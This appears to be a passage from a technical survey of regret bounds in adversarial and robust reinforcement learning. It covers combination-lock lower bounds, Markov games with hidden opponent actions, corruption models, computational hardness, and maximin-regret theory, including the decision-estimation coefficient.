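Twenty steps are therefore manageable in a fast simulator. But every ten additional steps multiply the number of sequences by about a thousand, so there are about 1.1 trillion at H = 40. After ten billion episodes, the learner would still have lost more than 0.99 per episode on average. If only the rewards changed in a problem of the same size, the upper bound H·X·√(AK) would be about 0.045 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

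No problem with changing transitions can be much harder than the lock. For S states and A actions, Schlisselberg and colleagues prove upper and lower regret bounds of order √(A^H·SK), which match up to powers of H and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every policy. After each episode, it updates all the policies that would have taken the same actions along the observed trajectory. If transitions are deterministic within an episode, the policies fall into at most A^H such groups, which act like the arms of a bandit.

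### An opponent with hidden actions

Tian and colleagues use the lock to prove a theorem about two-player zero-sum Markov games, in which the next state depends on both players' actions. The learner controls one player and sees the states and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions. If the opponent changes its policy between episodes, the learner faces different transitions even though the rules of the game stay fixed.

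Four opponent actions are enough to reproduce the lock:

| Opponent's action | If the learner plays 0 | If the learner plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | label stays | label stays |
| 2 | label switches | label switches |
| 3 | label stays | label switches |
| 4 | label switches | label stays |

In a live state, the opponent plays 3 or 4, whichever makes the correct action lead to the next live state. In a dead state, it plays 1 or 2, which sends the learner to the next dead state whatever the learner does. The learner then sees exactly what it would see in the lock. Theorem 1 of the paper therefore gives the same lower bound, of order min{√(2^H·K), K}, for a game with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

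The proof needs a small repair. The appendix describes the reward as a fixed function of the state, but the final state with the higher reward changes between episodes. The opponent must therefore also control the reward through its last action, as the main text assumes.

Because of the theorem, Tian and colleagues instead compare the learner with the maximin value, and they give an algorithm whose regret against that value is of order K^(2/3).

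### What the learner would need to see

This game would be easy if the learner could see the opponent's actions. The opponent plays 3 or 4 only in live states, so the learner would notice a mistake one step later and could work out the code digit by digit.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) show in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that in other games, seeing the opponent's actions does not help. Their opponent plays the same policy in every episode, but its actions can depend on what has happened earlier in the episode. The players take turns, with the learner picking one of four actions and the opponent's action then determining the next observation. Until the end of the episode, this observation is the same whatever the learner picks. At the end, the opponent chooses a rewarding observation only if the learner has followed a hidden sequence of actions.

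The learner therefore gets no information from the opponent's actions that it doesn't already get from the states. An episode of H steps gives the learner about H/2 turns, so there are on the order of 4^(H/2) = 2^H sequences, and the regret is at least of order min{K, 2^H}. Liu and colleagues also show that the regret can be of order min{K, 2^H}/H even if the opponent only picks one of H memoryless policies at random before each episode.

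The exponential lower bound no longer applies if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode and the benchmark is the best Markov policy, which chooses its action from the current step and state alone. The learner can then estimate the fixed rules of the game and work out what any other policy would have earned against that opponent. Liu and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm with regret of order √(H⁴S²AK), where A is the number of action pairs. In the lock example, the learner could read the code from a single revealed policy.

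Schlisselberg and colleagues separate the effect of unseen rewards from that of unseen transitions. Both may change arbitrarily between episodes, and the benchmark is again the best Markov policy:

| Revealed in full after each episode | Order of the regret |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | √(H³SK log A) |
| Transitions only | between √(H³SAK) and √(H³S²AK log A) |
| Rewards only | at least √(A^(H−1)·SK) |
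| Neither | √(A^H·SK), up to powers of H and logarithms |

The regret is exponential in the horizon H only when the transitions are hidden. Revealing every reward barely helps, because the learner still can't tell which states other actions would have led to.

### A benchmark with memory

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some Markov policy is always optimal. When transitions change between episodes, a history-dependent policy, which can also use what happened earlier in the episode, may do better in hindsight than every Markov policy. Theorem 8 of Liu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to compete with the best history-dependent policy.

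The game has one state, and each player has two actions. The learner receives a reward of 1 if its final action in the episode matches the opponent's final action, and 0 otherwise. Before each episode, the opponent chooses its H actions by tossing a fair coin for each. The opponent's final action is therefore independent of everything the learner has seen, so every learner has an expected reward of ½ per episode.

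A history-dependent policy chosen in hindsight can earn almost 1 per episode by using the opponent's first H − 1 actions to look up the last one. When K is much smaller than 2^(H−1), the number of possible sequences of first H − 1 actions, most sequences occur at most once, so the policy can match the opponent nearly every time. The regret is therefore at least of order min{K, 2^H}.

Revealing the opponent's policy after each episode does not help the learner, because the next sequence comes from new coin tosses. Even a learner that knew from the start how the opponent draws its sequences would earn only ½.

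Since every learner has the same expected reward here, we can calculate the expected regret directly. For H = 20:

| Episodes K | Regret against the best Markov policy | Regret against the best history-dependent policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 4,950 |
| 1 million | 400 | 267,000 |
| 100 million | 4,000 | 2.9 million |

The best Markov policy can only choose a fixed last action, so it gains only from a chance imbalance between the opponent's zeros and ones. A history-dependent policy can fit 524,288 separate entries to the opponent's random choices. For large K, its advantage grows like √(2^H·K), which is larger than the theorem's bound.

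In the lock, the learner fails to find a fixed code that would keep earning reward in future episodes. The matching game has no policy like that, since the one that wins in hindsight would earn only ½ on new episodes. The matching game's lower bound is therefore a reason not to use the best policy in hindsight as the benchmark against an opponent with many policies.

If the opponent uses only a few policies and reveals them, low regret against history-dependent policies is achievable again. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against them grows like √K, with a coefficient polynomial in the number of policies the opponent uses. When the transitions remain hidden, allowing history-dependent policies increases the worst-case regret. Schlisselberg and colleagues report that Yudan Wang and colleagues, in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found a rate of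 √((SA)^H·K), where the exponential factor also depends on the number of states.

### Limits on the adversary

The adversary in the lock changes the transitions at every step of every episode. Weaker adversaries cause less regret, and two papers measure their strength in different ways.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure how far the transitions stray from a fixed reference P. Their total corruption is

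C = min_P Σ_k Σ_h max_{s,a} Σ_s' |P_{k,h}(s' | s, a) − P_h(s' | s, a)|,

where P_{k,h} are the transitions at step h of episode k. C is zero if the transitions never change and at most 2HK. Ignoring factors of S, A and H, the regret of their algorithm is of order √K + C, even if the adversary also changes the rewards arbitrarily.

If the transitions change in 1,000 out of a million 20-step episodes, C is at most 40,000, which adds on the order of 0.04 per episode to the bound. In the lock, the best reference gives each label probability ½, so each of the 19 transitions in an episode adds 1 to the corruption. C is then 19K and the bound is useless, as it must be for K below 2^20.

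The algorithm estimates P from observed frequencies, as it would without an adversary. After m visits to a state-action pair, corruption can shift these frequencies by at most about C/m, so the algorithm widens its margin of error by a term of that order. It also adds a bonus for rarely visited states, since corrupted data could otherwise make the best policy look worse than it is. The first version of the algorithm requires C as an input, but Jin and colleagues then give a general method that removes this requirement.

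Regret here is measured under the transitions that actually occurred. Earlier work on corrupted training data measured it in the clean environment. The two measures differ by at most on the order of the total corruption in transitions and rewards.

A bound that adds up all changes can be too pessimistic. If one step is unreliable in every episode, as with a vulnerable router on an otherwise stable network, C is of order K and the bound is linear in K. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore count the steps at which the adversary may act. The adversary can choose any transitions at Λ fixed steps and may change rewards at every step, while transitions at the other steps follow fixed but unknown probabilities.

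If the Λ steps are consecutive, the leading term of their bound against Markov policies is of order H·√(S³·A^(Λ+1)·K). The exponent of A cannot be smaller in general, because a lock opened by a sequence of Λ + 1 actions needs only Λ changing transitions. With A = 2 and Λ = 3, the factor A^(Λ+1) is 16 for any episode length. If all 19 transitions of a 20-step episode can change, it is about a million.

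The method splits the probability of visiting a state into two factors. The first is the probability of reaching the state if the adversarial steps turn out in a particular way. It depends only on the fixed transitions, so it is the same in every episode and the learner can estimate it. The second is the probability that the adversarial steps turn out that way. The algorithm combines this second factor with the changing rewards, which reduces the problem to one with fixed transitions. However, it must keep track of every possible outcome of the adversarial steps, and the number of outcomes grows exponentially with Λ.

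Against history-dependent policies, the exponential factor also depends on the number of states, and the leading term becomes H·S^Λ·√(S·A^(Λ+1)·K). If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of steps and learn which copy to use. For H = 20 and Λ = 3, that takes about a thousand copies. This approach adds a term of order K^(2/3) to the regret, which Schlisselberg and colleagues think a better method could reduce.

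### Enough data but too much computation

The results above concern the number of episodes and place no limit on the learner's computing power. In 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues proved a computational hardness result for a learner that sees all rewards and transitions after each episode. Such a learner can achieve low regret with Hedge, which keeps a weight for every policy and increases it according to what the policy would have earned.

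The number of episodes that Hedge needs depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2^40 deterministic Markov policies, or about 1.1 trillion. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret after 10,000 episodes is at most about 370. But the learner must update a trillion weights after each episode. Liu and colleagues describe the 2013 result as showing that avoiding this kind of computation is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. In that problem, the learner must identify a hidden set of bits from examples that give their parity, some of which are wrong.

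Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for games. No algorithm can achieve low regret in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. This holds even if the learner knows the rules and the opponent picks from a small known set of policies and reveals its choice after each episode.

The proof turns 3-SAT into a game. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies all of m clauses, each of which involves three variables. Before each episode, the adversary secretly picks a clause at random. The learner then sets one variable per step and earns 1 if its assignment satisfies that clause. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the best fixed policy earns 1 in every episode, and a learner with low regret must earn nearly as much. If no assignment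 does, every assignment earns at most 1 − 1/m on average. We can therefore tell from the learner's total reward whether all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

As written, the game lets the learner see the opponent's action after the first step, and this action identifies the clause. A learner with memory could then set the remaining variables to satisfy that clause, even if no assignment satisfies every clause. The proof also works for learners with memory if the opponent moves second and its action specifies only the next state, as in the paper's other constructions.

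For n = 20, a computer can check all 1,048,576 assignments in about a second. The lock with H = 20 has the same number of codes, but the learner must play at least one full episode to test each code, and faster computation doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed.

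## Learning against an adversary, measured by the maximin value

The exponential lower bound for changing transitions applies to hindsight regret, but not to regret against the maximin value, the reward the learner could have guaranteed. In the combination lock, the opponent can always send the learner to the dead state, so no policy guarantees more than the dead state's reward. Every policy earns at least that much, so no learner has positive regret against the maximin value, however long the episode is.

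The lock also shows a weakness of this benchmark. Entering the right code would earn more in every episode, but a learner can have zero maximin regret without ever finding it. The benchmark is demanding only if the model restricts the adversary enough for the learner to guarantee a worthwhile return.

### Models that leave part of the environment open

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory of this benchmark. Its setting has no nominal environment. The agent learns in the same environment where it collects reward, and it does not know the robust sets, which need not be balls. Appel and Kosoy argue that an exact model of the physical world would be far too large for any agent to learn. For instance, a self-driving car can learn roughly how traffic moves, but not the habits of every driver. A model in their framework can describe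 the predictable part and leave the rest unspecified.

In each of K rounds, the agent picks an action a, sees an outcome o and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on both. A model M assigns to each action a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. The adversary picks a distribution from this set in every round, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed reward of an action is

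f_M(a) = min_{P ∈ M(a)} E_P[reward],

and the maximin value of the model is max_a f_M(a). The agent knows a class of models that contains the true one. Its maximin regret is

Regret(K) = K · max_a f_M(a) − E[total reward],

for the worst adversary that M allows. Episodic reinforcement learning is a special case in which an "action" is a whole policy and an "outcome" is a whole trajectory.

The same environment can fit several models. A road on which cars never skid fits both a model that allows skids in up to 10% of episodes and a model that rules them out. If the class contains both models, an agent with low regret for every model must earn nearly as much on this road as the second model guarantees. The agent therefore benefits from a harmless environment, provided that some model in the class rules out the harm.

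*Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) studied an earlier special case. Transitions are arbitrary in some unknown parts of the state space and follow fixed probabilities in the rest. In Appel and Kosoy's terms, each transition set is either a single distribution or a known set. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret bounds are similar to those for an environment without an adversary.

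### The two-state example again

In the two-state example, the learner trained on a dry road and never saw the skid that its robust value depended on. Suppose the learner now trains on the real road, where the adversary can cause a skid at each step with probability up to ρ = 0.1. In a skid at step 2, the better action leads back to the good state with probability between 0.8 and 1, and the worse action does so with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The versions M₀ and M₁ still differ only in which action is better. The maximin value is 2.79 in both, the same as the best robust value before.

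The agent's reward depends on what the adversary does. The last three rows of the table assume that the adversary does as much damage as it can after the first step:

| Skids at the first step | Reward, better action | Regret | Reward, worse action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none later | 3.00 | −0.21 | 3.00 | −0.21 |
| None | 2.90 | −0.11 | 2.90 | −0.11 |
| 5% of episodes | 2.845 | −0.055 | 2.825 | −0.035 |
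| 10% of episodes | 2.79 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.04 |

The worse action causes positive regret only if the car skids at the first step in more than about 7.3% of episodes. The adversary therefore cannot cause regret without supplying the data that were missing in the original example.

A simple learner can use these data by alternating between the two actions for its first 600 skids, then keeping the action that escaped more often. Each skid with the wrong action adds at most 0.4 to the regret, so the test adds at most 120. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the learner keeps the wrong action with probability at most e^(−12), even if the adversary adapts to it. Over a million episodes, this error adds about 0.25 to the expected regret. The total is about 120, compared with a robust regret of at least 20,000 in one of the versions under the original protocol.

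The adversary can also behave exactly like the nominal environment, in which case the agent sees the same data as in the original example. In one of the versions, its robust regret is still at least 0.02 per episode on average, but its maximin regret is −0.21 per episode in both. Since the data and the policies are the same, the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. Robust regret uses each policy's worst-case performance, while maximin regret uses only what the agent actually earned.

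Low maximin regret is therefore a weaker guarantee than low robust regret for anyone who wants to train a policy and deploy it unchanged. Low robust regret yields a policy that does well in the worst case, which low maximin regret may not do. After a million dry episodes, the agent still doesn't know how to steer out of a skid, so it has to keep learning from real skids after deployment.

### Regret among models that fit the data

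For a general class of models, Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of learning with a decision-estimation coefficient, an idea from work by Foster and colleagues on models that assign a single distribution to each action. In each round, a good learner should either earn nearly the maximin value or collect data that rule out some models. The coefficient measures how much regret is still possible under models the data would not rule out.

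To define it, we need to say when a model fits a forecast. Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance D, where D² = ½ Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))². For two coins close to fair whose heads probabilities differ by Δ, D² is about Δ²/2. The distance from a set of distributions Ψ to another set Φ is

D(Ψ → Φ) = max_{P ∈ Ψ} min_{Q ∈ Φ} D(P, Q).

This distance is one-sided. Suppose the forecast is a fair coin and the model allows any heads probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The distance from the forecast to the model is zero because the model allows a fair coin. The distance from the model to the forecast is positive, but this does not count against the model, because an adversary may use only some of its options. Data can therefore never refute a model by being more regular than the model requires.

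Now fix a forecast M̄, which gives the learner's current prediction for each action. The learner chooses a probability distribution w over actions. An opponent then puts nonnegative weights μ on the models in the class, with a total of at most 1. The coefficient at radius ε is

min_w max_μ E[ max f_M − f_M̄(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε²,

where E sums over models with weights μ and over actions with probabilities w. The term max f_M is the maximin value of M, and f_M̄(a) is the reward that the forecast predicts for action a. We write dec(ε) for the largest value of this coefficient over all forecasts.

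The cutoff is gradual because the weights can add up to less than 1. For example, a model at squared distance 2ε² can still count with half weight. Appel and Kosoy call this version "fuzzy" and introduced it because a sharp cutoff gave no regret guarantee for models slightly beyond it.

For example, take a bandit with N arms and a forecast that every arm gives reward 1 with probability ½. In model i, arm i gives reward 1 with probability at least ½ + Δ, and the other arms' rewards are unrestricted. The class contains these models for every small Δ. If the learner picks all arms equally often, the average squared distance to model i is about Δ²/(2N), so the constraint allows Δ up to √(2N)·ε. For eight arms and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.04 per round. With ε = 1/√K, the total over K rounds is of order √(NK), the usual bandit rate.

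### From forecasts to decisions

The coefficient also gives an algorithm. In each round, an estimator produces a forecast, and the learner draws its action from the distribution w that minimises the coefficient for this forecast. It discards models that have accumulated too much distance from past forecasts. Let β be a bound on the total squared distance from the forecasts to the true model, and let α be a bound on how much the forecasts overestimate the reward in total. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, then

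Regret(K) ≤ 2K · dec(√(β/K)) + α + 2Kδ.

The bound on overestimation is necessary because a forecast can be consistent with the true model and still be too high. Suppose the model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose actual reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model, but a learner that relies on it will receive 0.1 less than forecast in every round.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market. It gives each model an account, uses that account to bet against the forecast whenever the model and the forecast disagree, and sets the forecast so that the total wealth stays constant whatever happens. The true model's account would grow if the forecasts were often far from that model's predictions, but no account can hold more than the total wealth. For a finite class, this limits β to ln(2 × number of models / δ). With 1,000 models and δ = 0.001,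 β is about 14.5 for any number of rounds. The estimator uses another account to bet that rewards will be lower than forecast, which keeps α at order √K.

### The lower bound

Appel and Kosoy's lower bound holds for any class of models. Let r be a number between 0 and 1 such that dec(ε)/ε^r goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, and let ε_K = 1/√(K ln K). Then every learner has, on some model in the class, regret of at least order

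K · dec(ε_K^(1/(1−r))).

The proof resembles the two-point argument. It starts from the forecast for which the coefficient at radius η = ε_K^(1/(1−r)) is largest. Appel and Kosoy show that this forecast can be a single distribution for each action. When the learner runs in an environment that follows the forecast, it takes each action with some frequency. By the definition of the coefficient, for these frequencies some weighted group of models lies within an average squared distance of η² of the forecast and has maximin values that exceed the learner's average reward by dec(η).

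For each model in the group, the adversary plays the allowed distribution closest to the forecast. The learner's data then change very little, so its choices do too. Over K rounds, the change in its choices is at most √(200 K ln K)·η in total variation. For large K, the average regret per round is therefore at least

dec(η) − √2·η − √(200 K ln K)·η.

At this radius η, √(K ln K)·η equals η^r, which is much smaller than dec(η) by assumption. The first term therefore dominates when K is large.

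The upper and lower bounds nearly match for single-valued models but not here, because the lower bound evaluates the coefficient at a radius well below 1/√K. At a radius of 1/√K, the last term of the formula would exceed 1, making the bound useless. The proof subtracts a full unit of reward for every change in the learner's choices, whereas in the bandit proof from the first section, a change in one quarter of the rounds was harmless because each changed round was worth only ε.

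Leaving out logarithms and estimation errors, Appel and Kosoy compare the bounds for three rates:

| dec(ε) shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | K^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | K^(3/4) | K^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | K^(5/6) | K^(3/4) |

The lower bound is already trivial when the coefficient shrinks like ε^(2/3). It is also trivial for the ordinary bandit, where a lower bound of order √(NK) is known.

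But the two exponents move together towards 1 as the coefficient shrinks more slowly, and this is enough to decide which classes allow regret of order K^(1−α) for some α > 0. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, as 1/ln(1/ε) does, then the worst-case regret of every learner eventually exceeds K^q for every q < 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power, the algorithm above achieves K^(1−α), provided that an estimator exists whose errors also grow more slowly than K by some power. The prediction market is such an estimator for every finite class. (A coefficient that keeps switching between fast and slow decay as ε shrinks could escape both results.)

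### Finite states and actions

Tian and colleagues gave the first bound that grows more slowly than K for robust problems with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm is a form of V-learning, the method mentioned earlier for ordinary games. It estimates the value of each state but not of each action, so it works without a record of the opponent's actions.

Older versions of this method can have linear regret against an arbitrary opponent. Tian and colleagues fix this by giving more weight to recent episodes. A parameter G ≥ 1 controls how quickly the algorithm forgets, and the regret is at most of order

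√(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G + H²S,

up to logarithms. With G = 1 the second term is linear in K. Increasing G reduces this term but makes the estimates noisier, since they rest on fewer episodes. The best choice gives H²(SAK²)^(1/3) once K is at least H³SA and large enough for the last term to be negligible. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the number of opponent actions does not appear in the bound.

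Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on K to √K, with a bound of H√(S³AK), again up to logarithms. They assume that rewards add up to at most about 1 per episode, while Tian and colleagues allow up to 1 per step. If rewards can reach 1 per step, Appel and Kosoy's bound becomes H²√(S³AK). This is smaller than Tian and colleagues' bound only when K exceeds about S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

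The class of all finite robust problems is too rich to estimate directly, so Appel and Kosoy replace each problem with a simpler one that has the same guarantee. For each state and step, the simpler model has one recommended action and a lower bound on that action's expected reward plus the value of the next state. It places no constraints on other actions. These bounds are enough to secure the maximin value, so the agent never has to learn the full transition sets. The estimation error β for the simpler models is of order HS². The coefficient, with a distance adapted to this problem, is of order √(HSA)·ε. Multiplying K by √(HSA)·√(HS²/K) gives H√(S³AK).

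The lower bound comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. If every transition set contains a single distribution, the adversary has no choice and the maximin value is the ordinary optimal value. The bound of order √(H³SAK) from the first section therefore applies, or √(HSAK) on Appel and Kosoy's scale. This leaves a gap of a factor of S√H, which is about 45 for ten states and 20 steps. Their general lower bound doesn't help because its coefficient shrinks linearly in ε.

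### Stronger benchmarks

Two later papers address the weakness of the maximin value against an opponent that plays badly. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduces "empirical Nash-value regret", which is stricter than maximin regret. If the opponent never changes its policy, this regret equals hindsight regret, so the learner must find the best response. If the opponent switches policies L times in K episodes, the regret bound is of order √(LK), ignoring other factors, and it is never worse than order K^(2/3). For L = 10 and a million episodes, these rates are about 3,200 and 10,000.

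*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of order H^(3/2)·S√(AK) on the same stricter regret against arbitrary opponents. The paper describes the worst-case √K rate as previously an open question, although Appel and Kosoy had already obtained that rate for maximin regret. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the new bound exceeds the lower bound from ordinary reinforcement learning by a factor of √S, up to logarithmic factors.

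### Can a computer run the algorithm?

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret of order √K, with a coefficient polynomial in H, S and A. Such algorithms exist for learners that see the opponent's actions, including one by Tian and colleagues with regret of order √(H⁵ABSK), where B is the number of opponent actions. But Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural to assume that the learner sees these actions when the "opponent" stands for unknown features of the environment. The algorithm by Liu, Luo and colleagues keeps a collection of candidate predictions of future losses, each with its own policy. If it runs in polynomial time, it also resolves Appel and Kosoy's question.

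*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related problem without states. Each arm x is a point in one ball, and each outcome y is a point in another. Unknown linear equations connect the arm to the average outcome, but they may leave some directions of y free for the adversary to choose. The reward is a known linear function of x and y.

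The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid describing the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. It scores each arm based on the worst outcome for that arm, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count less. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid, then expands the ellipsoid to include the new direction. This can happen only about log K times. Between expansions, the agent earns nearly what it expected, so its regret is small. As in the two-state example, the agent doesn't need to learn about directions that the adversary doesn't use, and may never do so.

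The regret is of order √K up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on √K because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with improving their earlier rate of K^(2/3) to √K.

The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true model is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known model is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

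These hardness results leave open whether finite robust Markov decision processes can be learned efficiently. If the transition sets are known and the worst distribution in each is easy to find, the robust Bellman equation gives the best policy in polynomial time, so any difficulty would have to come from learning the sets. Kosoy and Pathak list efficient learners for Appel and Kosoy's setting as an open problem.
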